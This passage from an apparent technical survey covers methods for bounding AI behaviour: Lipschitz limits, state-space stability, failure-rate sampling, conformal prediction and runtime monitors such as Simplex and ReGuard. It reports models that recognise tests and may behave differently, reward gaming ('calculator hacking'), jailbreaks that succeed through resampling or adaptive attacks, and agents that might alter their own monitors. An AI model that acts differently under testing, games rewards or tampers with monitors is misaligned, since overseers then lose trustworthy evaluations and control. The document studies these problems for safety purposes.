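Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, have since trained image classifiers with one to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the largest model classified 57.0% of images correctly. For 41.2% of images, its answer was correct and provably stayed the same under any change to the image with a Euclidean length of up to 36/255. An attacker limited to this length could change one colour value of one pixel by 14% of its range, or spread a change of the same total length over the image.

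LipNeXt uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so the product of their norms is exactly 1 and a difference between two inputs survives. If each norm were only kept at or below 1, the difference could nearly vanish. Layers that each shrink it by 10% would leave only 0.02% of it after 80 layers. Instead of using attention, LipNeXt moves information between neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some of the numbers sideways.

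Orthogonal matrices seem to suit language models less well. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, trained models with up to 3.1 billion parameters and found that making whole weight matrices orthogonal substantially raised the loss. This constraint removes about half of a square matrix's degrees of freedom. Requiring orthogonality only within blocks of 32 rows raised the loss by only about 0.005 for the smallest model and 0.001 for the largest. But a matrix with 32 such blocks can still have a norm of 5.7, and these models also learn a separate scale for every row. The experiments tested performance and did not include Lipschitz bounds.

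Other recent methods bound only part of a language model. *mHC* (2025) widens the path that carries activations from layer to layer into several parallel streams, and mixes the streams with matrices of norm at most 1. The norm of their product therefore can't grow with depth, but *mHC* doesn't constrain the attention and feedforward blocks. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image models.

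### Does useful attention require high sensitivity?

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a global Lipschitz limit inherently conflicts with good performance on algorithmic tasks. These tasks often require a model to pick out one token and ignore the rest, for example to copy a number from the right line of a table, but the limit forces attention to spread more evenly. The paper cites earlier experiments as support, including those of Newhouse and colleagues, but doesn't prove the claim.

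For one token out of 1,000 to get 99% of the attention, its score must exceed the others by about 11.5. In the strictest design of Newhouse and colleagues, each score lies between −1 and 1 before any extra scaling, so the gap is at most 2 and the token gets at most about 0.7% of the attention.

So the argument is right about the strictest limit. But if the matrices that produce the scores could each stretch vectors by a factor of 2.4, a gap of 11.5 would be possible, and the required gap grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. One sharp attention layer therefore loosens the model's overall bound by a tolerable amount. If a model needs sharp attention in dozens of layers, each one loosens the bound, and the product rule multiplies these increases together. The experiments don't show how much of the lost accuracy is due to attention, because Newhouse and colleagues constrained all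 the weights at once.

### State-space models

State-space models avoid attention by keeping a memory of fixed size and updating it at every token. In the simplest version, each number s in the memory follows

s(t+1) = a s(t) + b u(t),

where u is the layer's input. This is the tank's equation again, except that the developer chooses a. If |a| is below 1 and u stays between −1 and 1, then s eventually stays within about |b|/(1 − |a|). With a = 0.9 and b = 1, the limit is 10. With a = 1.01, an initial value would grow about 21,000-fold over 1,000 tokens. Writing a as e^(−δ) with δ above zero rules out unstable values, whatever training does.

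With many variables, a becomes a matrix and its eigenvalues must be smaller than 1 in size. That is enough only if the matrix stays fixed. In newer models such as Mamba, which Nosrati and colleagues cite as an example of state-space ideas in language models, the matrix depends on the current token. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) and the matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5) both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, yet alternating between them makes some states grow about 4.5-fold every two steps. Mamba avoids this because its matrices are diagonal, so each number in the memory evolves separately and can't make another grow.

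Nosrati and colleagues present stability analysis of this kind as a way to ensure bounded and reliable outputs. The theorem does bound the internal signals, but it holds for every sequence of tokens, including harmful replies, so it cannot rule them out. Layer normalisation already limits the size of the vectors that enter each block of an ordinary transformer, and such models can still write harmful text.

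Stability does not seem to reduce performance much, since it is already part of Mamba's standard design. Gu and Dao, who introduced Mamba in 2023, reported that a version with three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. In 2024, Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA compared models with eight billion parameters. The pure state-space models did as well as the transformer on many tasks but were worse at copying from the prompt and learning from examples in it. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

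The weakness at copying is related to the stability condition. With a = 0.99, less than 1% of a stored value remains after 500 tokens. Mamba can use values closer to 1 when information must be kept longer, but its memory still has a fixed size. The hybrid regains the ability to copy through attention, which the eigenvalue condition doesn't cover. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues list these newer state-space models among the open problems for control theorists.

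### Weighted automata

Agarwal and colleagues propose to replace the transformer with a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine with a finite number of states. It has one matrix M for each token, plus a start vector λ and an end vector μ. The value that it assigns to a text w₁w₂…wₙ, such as a probability, is

f(w) = λᵀ M(w₁) M(w₂) … M(wₙ) μ.

The first of the conversion's two steps rewrites attention as a computation that reads the tokens one by one, keeping a running total of the weights and a running average of the values. As published, the computation ends by dividing by the total a second time, and omitting that division gives the correct output. The computation uses the last token's query vector from the start, so if the last token isn't available in advance, a single pass would have to track every possible query.

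The second step builds a table called a Hankel matrix, with a row for every beginning of a text and a column for every ending. Each entry is the model's value for the two joined. For example, if a text's value halves with every added token, each entry is a number for the beginning times a number for the ending, so the table has rank 1 and an automaton with one state reproduces it. In general, the rank equals the number of states needed. When the rank is too high, the method keeps the r most important components and extracts an automaton with r states.

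The obstacle is the table's size, which grows exponentially with the length of the beginnings and endings. With a vocabulary of 30,000 and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, the table has about 8 × 10^17 entries, and the method needs another table of that size for every token in the vocabulary. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this growth kept them from testing the method on real transformers. Their theory covers only one attention layer and leaves out the feedforward networks and further layers of a real model.

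The difference between the original model and the automaton can be bounded. For texts up to the chosen length, the conversion is exact if the table's rank is at most r. Otherwise, the error for each text is proportional to what the approximation leaves out. The total error is the sum of the errors on these texts plus twice the probability of longer ones. Two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2 on this measure, so a larger total is meaningless, and the total can easily get that large. For example, an error of one in a million on each of the 900 million texts of at most two tokens could add up to 900.

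### Transformer programs

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) work with C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how often a condition has held so far in a text. For example, a program can recognise correctly nested brackets by checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals match at the end. Earlier researchers conjectured that C-RASP can express exactly the tasks that transformers can learn from short texts and then perform on longer ones.

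Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and use the model checker Kind2 to prove properties of them. Such a proof can cover strings of every length, whereas a search through the tree of possible replies has to stop after a few tokens. No algorithm can succeed on every C-RASP program, but this method often works on small ones. Given a program for each of 18 simple artificial languages, the tool tried to find a simpler program and prove that the two always give the same output. It succeeded for 15 of them within five minutes each, and the proofs took 10 to 91 seconds.

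The tool writes the programs from labelled examples, not from trained transformers. It makes random changes to a program and mostly keeps those that improve it. With 1,000 example strings per language, it found programs that were right on all the test strings for 14 of the 18 languages. For nested brackets, the program was right on 99.5% of the test strings.

A developer could have a transformer label the examples, so that the program imitates the transformer. A score of 99.5% would then mean that the two disagreed on about one test string in 200. Kind2 might prove that the program never accepts a forbidden string, but the transformer could still accept one wherever they disagree. To apply the proof to the transformer, the developer would need to bound that disagreement for every string. Jiang and colleagues know of no method that extracts a C-RASP program from an ordinary trained transformer.

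## Estimating failure rates by sampling

A developer who can't prove that a model avoids a behaviour on every input string can make a weaker claim, such as that the behaviour occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million, with 95% confidence. Testing can support such a claim if the test conversations come from the same distribution as the real ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and a developer tests n independent ones. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5% for some value of p, a clean test rules out that value with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

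n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So n clean trials bound the failure rate at about 3/n. A bound of 1% takes 300 trials, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. A single failure among those three million raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, because it depends only on whether the model failed in each trial. A larger model therefore needs no more trials, although each one costs more to run. At 500 tokens per reply, three million replies come to 1.5 billion tokens, and a person or another model has to grade every reply. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the bound on the true rate doubles.

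### Dialogue as a control process

*GenCtrl* extends this argument from one kind of failure to a whole range of outputs. It treats a dialogue as a control process in which each turn is one step. The state is the dialogue so far, and the input is the user's next message. The output is a score computed from the model's latest reply, such as its length or a classifier's rating of its formality.

A formality score can take any value between 0 and 1, but prompts are discrete, so a model can reach only a countable set of exact scores. *GenCtrl* therefore divides the range into N bins and counts a score as reached if a sampled reply scores within a tolerance γ of it. To estimate which scores are reachable from a given opening, one draws the user's messages at random, runs m dialogues and records their scores.

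Consider a bin that a random dialogue hits with probability at least p. All m dialogues miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. Keeping this below δ requires

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N)/log(1 − p)).

The first term is there because m dialogues can't hit more than m bins. For N = 10, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the second term is 527.2, so 528 dialogues are enough. A single bin needs 299, which is the rule of three again. The required number grows slowly as bins are added, and 100 bins need only 757 dialogues. It grows much faster as outputs get rarer, reaching 5,296 with ten bins and p = 0.001.

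The bound holds for any model. When the researchers checked it on Gemma3-4B, it asked for 104 dialogues where about 40 would have been enough. (Anyone who reuses their worked example on toxicity should recalculate it, because it asks for 2,204 samples where the formula gives 5,073.)

To test controllability, *GenCtrl* asks which outputs a model can reach from a share of at least 1 − α of openings, instead of from every one. It samples k openings and keeps only the bins that all of them reached, with

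k ≥ log(εδ_C)/log(1 − α).

Here ε limits the error from bins that survive by luck, and δ_C is the allowed chance of exceeding that limit. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ_C = 0.025, k is 64. For an overall confidence of 95%, the estimates for all 64 openings must be correct at once, so each needs a confidence of about 99.96%. With ten bins and p = 0.05, that requires 198 dialogues per opening, or about 12,700 in total.

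### How controllable the models were

The experiments used α = 0.1 and p = 0.05. Three small language models received five worked examples with the first request, then feedback such as "too formal" over five turns. The table gives the share of the requested range that each model could reach from at least 90% of openings.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | below 100% | 100% | 100% |
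| An even or odd number, as requested | below 100% | 100% | below 100% |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | below 80% | below 80% | 80% |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

Success on one task didn't predict success on another. Qwen3-4B covered the whole range of formality but only 7% of the word lengths, and in the word-length task it often produced stock sentences about a quick brown fox. Without the worked examples, none of the three models covered the full range of formality. SmolLM3-3B usually produced an even or odd number as required, but its results varied with the opening, so it failed the controllability test.

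Feedback didn't always help either. When asked for a story that was 96.31% formal, Qwen3-4B wrote one that scored 99.72%. It was then told after each attempt that the story was too formal, but its next three scored 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%. Larger Qwen models covered more of the formality range, but even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested score by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for random scores. The image generator that was best at counting was typically off by 3.5 objects when asked for up to 20.

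### What the bound leaves out

With p = 0.05, an output that appears in 4% of dialogues counts as negligible. On a service with a million dialogues a day, it would appear in 40,000 of them. A developer can choose a smaller p, but the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/p.

The bound also depends on where the prompts come from. The requests in these experiments followed a fixed template in which only the requested value changed, and *GenCtrl* warns that its guarantees don't transfer to other inputs. A bin that the template never reached may be easy to reach with a different sentence. Bhargava and colleagues had to search for the short prompts that forced unlikely tokens, and random sampling would almost never have produced them.

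### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction applies similar reasoning to a model's answers. The system returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose a model is given a multiple-choice test, and 99 other questions with known answers are available for calibration. Each option's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives it. The threshold is the 90th smallest score among the right answers to the calibration questions. On a new question, the system returns every option whose score is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee assumes that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of the right answers' scores, 99 from calibration and one from the new question, are equally likely. The new question's right answer is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the returned set includes it at least 90%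 of the time.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested this on eight small language models in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026). On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the model ran with the same settings as during calibration. They then changed only the temperature and the quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. That rate fell to 63.9% on average and to 50.8% for the worst combination.

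Temperature alone can do this. Suppose the threshold keeps every option whose probability is at least 0.2, and the model gives 0.7 to a wrong answer and 0.3 to the right one. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to 0.845 and 0.155, so the right answer drops out of the set. Doula and Mühlhäuser restored coverage in nearly all cases by calibrating at every setting and using the loosest threshold, but the sets became larger.

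The text a model reads before it answers can have the same effect. In Hu and Su (2026), *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, coverage fell from 90% to 74% when other agents unanimously gave a wrong answer first. The 90% is also only an average over questions, so coverage can be too low on hard prompts and unnecessarily high on easy ones (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026, *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*).

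### Users who search for failures

Besides choosing unusual prompts, an attacker can send the same prompt many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' training. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

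Rewording a request can have an even larger effect. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make the paraphrases more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request, the estimated probability of such an answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

A developer can respond by sampling from an attack instead of from ordinary traffic. The rule of three then bounds the success rate of that attack, but a different attack may succeed much more often. For example, all 720 standard attacks on Gemma-2-9B with BarrierSteer failed. If the trials were independent, this would bound the success rate of the standard attacks at about 0.4%, but the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time.

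### Measuring rare failures with fewer samples

Direct sampling is wasteful when failures are rare, because almost every sample is a success. Importance sampling uses a second model that fails more often and corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues make this second model by steering a copy of the first towards unsafe replies. Each harmful reply x from the copy then counts as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model would write it and q(x) is the probability that the copy would. On average this gives the right answer, because

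Σ q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x),

where both sums run over the harmful replies.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the copy once in 10. Among 500 samples from the copy, about 50 are harmful and their average weight is 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the chance of seeing no harmful replies is 95%. In the experiments, importance sampling matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

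The result is an estimate, though, not an upper bound. If the original model has a kind of failure that the steered copy rarely produces, most runs will miss it and the estimate will be too low. For comparison, the researchers had only 10,000 direct samples per request, which is enough to confirm a rate of one in a thousand but not one in eight million. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.

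Other methods need no second model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If a reply has to pass three levels and has a 1% chance of passing each one it reaches, the event has a probability of one in a million, but estimating each 1% chance takes far fewer samples than estimating the full probability directly. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and shift their sampling towards unfinished replies whose activations suggest a failure is near.

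*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment. It fits a straight line on logarithmic scales to the ten riskiest queries in the test, then extends the line to the riskiest query that millions of users might send. The forecast can fail if the test is too small to show how the extremes behave.

### Long runs

Small failure rates add up over long runs. An agent that has a one in 10,000 chance of failing at each step has a 9.5% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent steps. Keeping that chance below 1% requires a rate of about one in 100,000 per step, and showing such a rate takes 300,000 steps without a failure. Completing 300 runs of 1,000 steps without a failure gives the same 1% bound from the same number of steps. Complete runs are the better unit to test because this bound doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

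*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a future in which more than a billion people run agents continuously, where even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen often. To show that the failure rate is that low, direct sampling would need three billion runs without a failure.

### Models that recognise tests

More samples don't help if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers did best.

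A model can recognise that it is being tested without saying so. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only for unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

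A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but if it does, sampling can underestimate its failure rate. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the measured rate will be one in 10,000, ten times too low, and running more tests won't correct the error. More realistic tests would help, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that models may recognise a test from some high-stakes tasks because developers probably don't yet use models for them.

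Real conversations can replace artificial tests for everyday misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cuts each off after a user's message and has an unreleased model write the next reply. The unreleased models suspected they were being tested about as often as models in real use did.

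The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service, which a larger sample would not have fixed. The method is also aimed at fairly common problems, since the rarest new misbehaviour they set out to detect occurs in about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

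### Updates and drift

Trials of an old model don't count towards estimating its replacement's failure rates, so each update requires new trials. Replaying conversations with the new model makes this less work, but its forecasts weren't always better than assuming that the rates would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the previous model's rates were about as good a forecast overall. Replaying did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

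The conversations also go out of date. OpenAI found that public chats collected two to three years earlier still gave useful predictions, but these were less useful for technical and agentic misbehaviour, where usage had changed most.

A developer can monitor for such changes and adjust. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studied systems that withhold unreliable outputs to keep the error rate among the remaining outputs below a target. If a model is wrong 24% of the time and the target is 10%, any such system must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs ((0.24 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10)). When Kotte calibrated a system on one dataset and used it on another, it missed the target in 14 of 16 cases, even when it kept adjusting its threshold. Under gradual drift, adjusting the threshold reduced violations from 60% to 4%. A more cautious monitor, which certifies a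 system only while the evidence supports it, correctly certified none of the 16. However, this monitor needs feedback on every output.

Detecting a change in the data is easier than measuring how much it has weakened a guarantee. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard drift detectors raised an alarm for all eight. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others, and the strength of the alarm was almost unrelated to the size of the drop. After an alarm, a developer still needs newly labelled data to find out whether the guarantee has failed.

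## Guaranteeing an agent's actions instead of its internals

Sampling measures one particular model, so developers have to repeat it after every update. Engineers who need to use a component they can't verify often let it propose actions. They then prove that the rest of the system will block any action that would lead to harm. The proof doesn't rely on any assumptions about the component, so it still holds when a developer installs a newer one.

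### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described this approach in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this approach with sorting. Suppose an engineer has a slow sorting program that she has proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast program may rearrange the list but can't add, delete or alter items. A short verified routine then checks whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program.

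Commands to a machine are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. It is easier to check whether a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe after the command, which is what the Simplex architecture does. A monitor passes on the complex controller's commands as long as this holds, and otherwise gives control to the backup. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main controller is supposed to keep the plane within the conditions that a simpler second controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

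The monitor relies on a set of recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as safe states from which the backup controller keeps every future state recoverable, so the set is forward invariant under that controller.

### A braking vehicle

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². From speed v, the vehicle needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. A state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least v²/10 metres away. At 30 metres, the vehicle hasn't hit anything yet, but the backup controller can no longer prevent a collision.

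Every half second, the monitor calculates where the proposed command would lead.

| Distance now | Proposed command | Distance after 0.5 s | Distance then needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 m | accelerate at 2 m/s² | 41.75 m | 44.1 m | brake |
| 52 m | keep the same speed | 42 m | 40 m | allow |
| 42 m | keep the same speed | 32 m | 40 m | brake |

In the last row, the vehicle brakes from 42 metres and stops 2 metres short of the obstacle. The vehicle is provably safe because it starts in a recoverable state, the monitor allows only commands that lead to another recoverable state, and braking also keeps the state recoverable. This proof holds even if the commands come from a language model, whatever its size.

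The proof depends on conditions outside the controller. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the same vehicle hits the obstacle at 8 m/s. If braking starts half a second late on a dry road, it hits at about 9 m/s. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the state is unrecoverable from the start, so the engineer also needs a model of what pedestrians might do.

The monitor and the backup also have to work. Sha requires that faults in the complex component can't corrupt them, that they run on time, and that they function despite the faults the engineer has planned for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design doesn't protect against a crash of the operating system that the monitor and backup run on. Corruption is a particular concern with AI agents, because an agent that can write and run code may be able to change a monitor on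 the same computer.

Some later designs don't need a verified backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace verification of the backup. In the vehicle, the backup would propose a complete plan that ends at a standstill, and the monitor would check the plan before allowing the next command. If a later plan failed the check, the vehicle would carry out the last one that had passed. In one of their case studies, F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions even though the networks sometimes give unsafe commands. The engineer still has to know which states are recoverable, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on switching safely.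 The monitor intervenes needlessly if the set of states treated as recoverable is too small, and too late if it is too large.

### The same idea for a software agent

Suppose an agent manages a bank account that holds £500 and must never be overdrawn. Rent of £400 is due next week, and no income is expected. The agent proposes a phone contract that costs £20 a month for a year. The first payment would leave £480, but the rent and the full contract add up to £640, so the monitor should refuse. Commitments play the same role here as the vehicle's speed.

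The guarantee holds for any agent, as long as every payment goes through the monitor and the monitor has a record of every commitment. But it only prevents overdrafts. The agent could still spend the remaining £100 on something useless or give it to a fraudster.

### When stopping is dangerous

In the account example the fallback is to refuse, as most guardrails for language models do. Refusing works well when doing nothing is safe. For instance, a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine can refuse another dose. But an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, whose fallback is a fixed roll and pull-up manoeuvre.

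Software agents can face similar problems. If an agent moving a company's database stops after deleting the old copy but before finishing the new one, the company has no complete copy. A developer can often prevent such problems by making more states recoverable, for example by keeping the old copy until the new one passes its checks, or by delaying payments for a day so that someone can cancel them. Some actions have no such remedy. For example, nobody can take back an email once someone has read it.

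### A guardrail that learns to recover

When nobody can write down a good fallback, one option is to train it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) did this for language-model agents in *From Refusal to Recovery*. Their guardrail, ReGuard, takes only text as input, such as a description of a road or a web page. Its state z encodes recent observations and actions. Failure is defined by the outcome and measured by a margin ℓ, which is positive while the world is safe and negative after a failure. In a shopping task, ℓ is the budget minus the total price of the items in the cart.

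The safety value of a state is the best worst margin that any policy could achieve from there:

V(z) = max over policies of min over time of ℓ.

The value of an action a is the smaller of the margin right after it and the expected value of the next state:

Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(s′), E[V(z′)]},

where s′ is the next state of the world and z′ the next encoded state. If Q is positive, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise ReGuard substitutes the action with the highest Q. For the vehicle at 42 metres, braking has a Q of 2, because the vehicle stops 2 metres short. Keeping the same speed has a Q of −8, because it would then need 8 metres more than it has. Unlike Karnik and Bansal's value for an unsteered model, this one assumes the best available recovery.

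A positive Q still doesn't rule out failure, even if training finds the exact solution. The formula averages over random outcomes, so an action with a 90% chance of leading to a value of 2 and a 10% chance of leading to −8 scores 1 and goes ahead. Training also uses a discounted version of the formula, which gives less weight to the distant future. Suppose a car will stay 1 metre from every obstacle until an unavoidable collision with a margin of −0.1. With Pandya and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, the score is slightly positive ten steps before the action that causes the collision.

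ReGuard is a version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, that learned by trial and error in simulators. Training took 66 hours on one consumer graphics card for a driving task and 150 hours for the shopping task. In the driving task, a car moves at constant speed past two obstacles, and the model can only steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows the results when each system drove by itself.

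| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller trained with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained on that controller's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o had no training for the task, and newer models may do better. ReGuard came fairly close to the controller that knew the true state, but it was poor at recognising danger. When its own fallback would fail to recover from a proposed action, ReGuard judged the action unsafe only 56% of the time. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates its ability to recover.

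They also used ReGuard to protect three other language models, without access to their weights. It raised the share of cars that reached the goal more than any other guardrail they tested did. A conventional guardrail that stopped the simulation whenever it detected danger had the fewest failures, but no more cars reached the goal than with no guardrail, and a real car can't stop instantly. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped, because the guardrail had learned to detect only actions that cause a collision at the next step. In the braking example, such a monitor would react with less than 10 metres left, when the vehicle needs 40.

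In the shopping task, the agent could remove at most five items to bring a cart below $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, while the model from which ReGuard was trained succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to show much. The simple rule of removing the most expensive item each time would be optimal here, and an engineer could verify it in minutes. A learned fallback is more useful in tasks where nobody knows such a rule.

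In a third task, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4% for an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% for one that responded only to urgent warnings. ReGuard was given the correct steering action in each case, so the task tested how well it could persuade the driver.

Pandya and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee, but they suggest that conformal prediction could add a statistical one after training. Their method also needs a simulator that reliably shows whether an action leads to harm, and no such simulator exists for many agent tasks.

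### World models learned from recordings

Robotics researchers have tried to do without the simulator. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Nobody has practical equations for how the sweets will move, so the researchers trained a neural network on recordings to predict what the robot will see after each action. They trained a classifier to recognize which predicted situations count as failures, then used the network's predictions to learn the safety value. In their experiments, the resulting filter reduced failures by 63.6% compared with an unprotected controller trained by imitation.

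Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfect solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. If no recording shows a bag tearing, the filter may not anticipate a tear. In one experiment, they limited each imagined sequence to 25 steps because longer ones could drift too far from the recordings.

| | Braking vehicle | ReGuard | Robot filter |
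|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the world | equations of motion | simulator, during training | network trained on recordings |
| Test for failure | distance to the obstacle | distance or budget | trained classifier |
| Fallback | braking | learned | learned |
| Guarantee | no collision, if the equations hold | none | at best, relative to the training data |

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that lets a user state the safety rule in ordinary language, such as which objects the robot must not disturb. One filter can then enforce many rules, but the meaning of each rule now also depends on a learned model. The filter reduced violations, but transferred only partly to rules that were not in its training data.

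### Guaranteed safe AI

A wider research programme, called guaranteed safe AI, aims to provide guarantees about the effects of powerful AI systems in general. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world
- a specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking by others, that the AI meets the specification in the world model

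For the braking vehicle, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is the requirement not to hit the obstacle, and a short proof shows that the vehicle meets this requirement. In harder cases, the world model can include probabilities, and the specification can limit the chance of harm.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the best-known project of this kind. The project's original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. The plan has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI because general models were improving so quickly that they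 would probably acquire the needed abilities anyway.

Ammann (2026), who succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million set aside for that work went to verification tools instead. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers also looked less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme has dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

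These changes are weak evidence about whether guaranteed safe AI is feasible, because ARIA made them in response to fast AI progress, not failed experiments. They do show a practical problem, which is that a verified gatekeeper can't protect anyone from an AI that people run without it. ARIA had thought developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, but now regards that hypothesis as false.

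### Cheaper proofs

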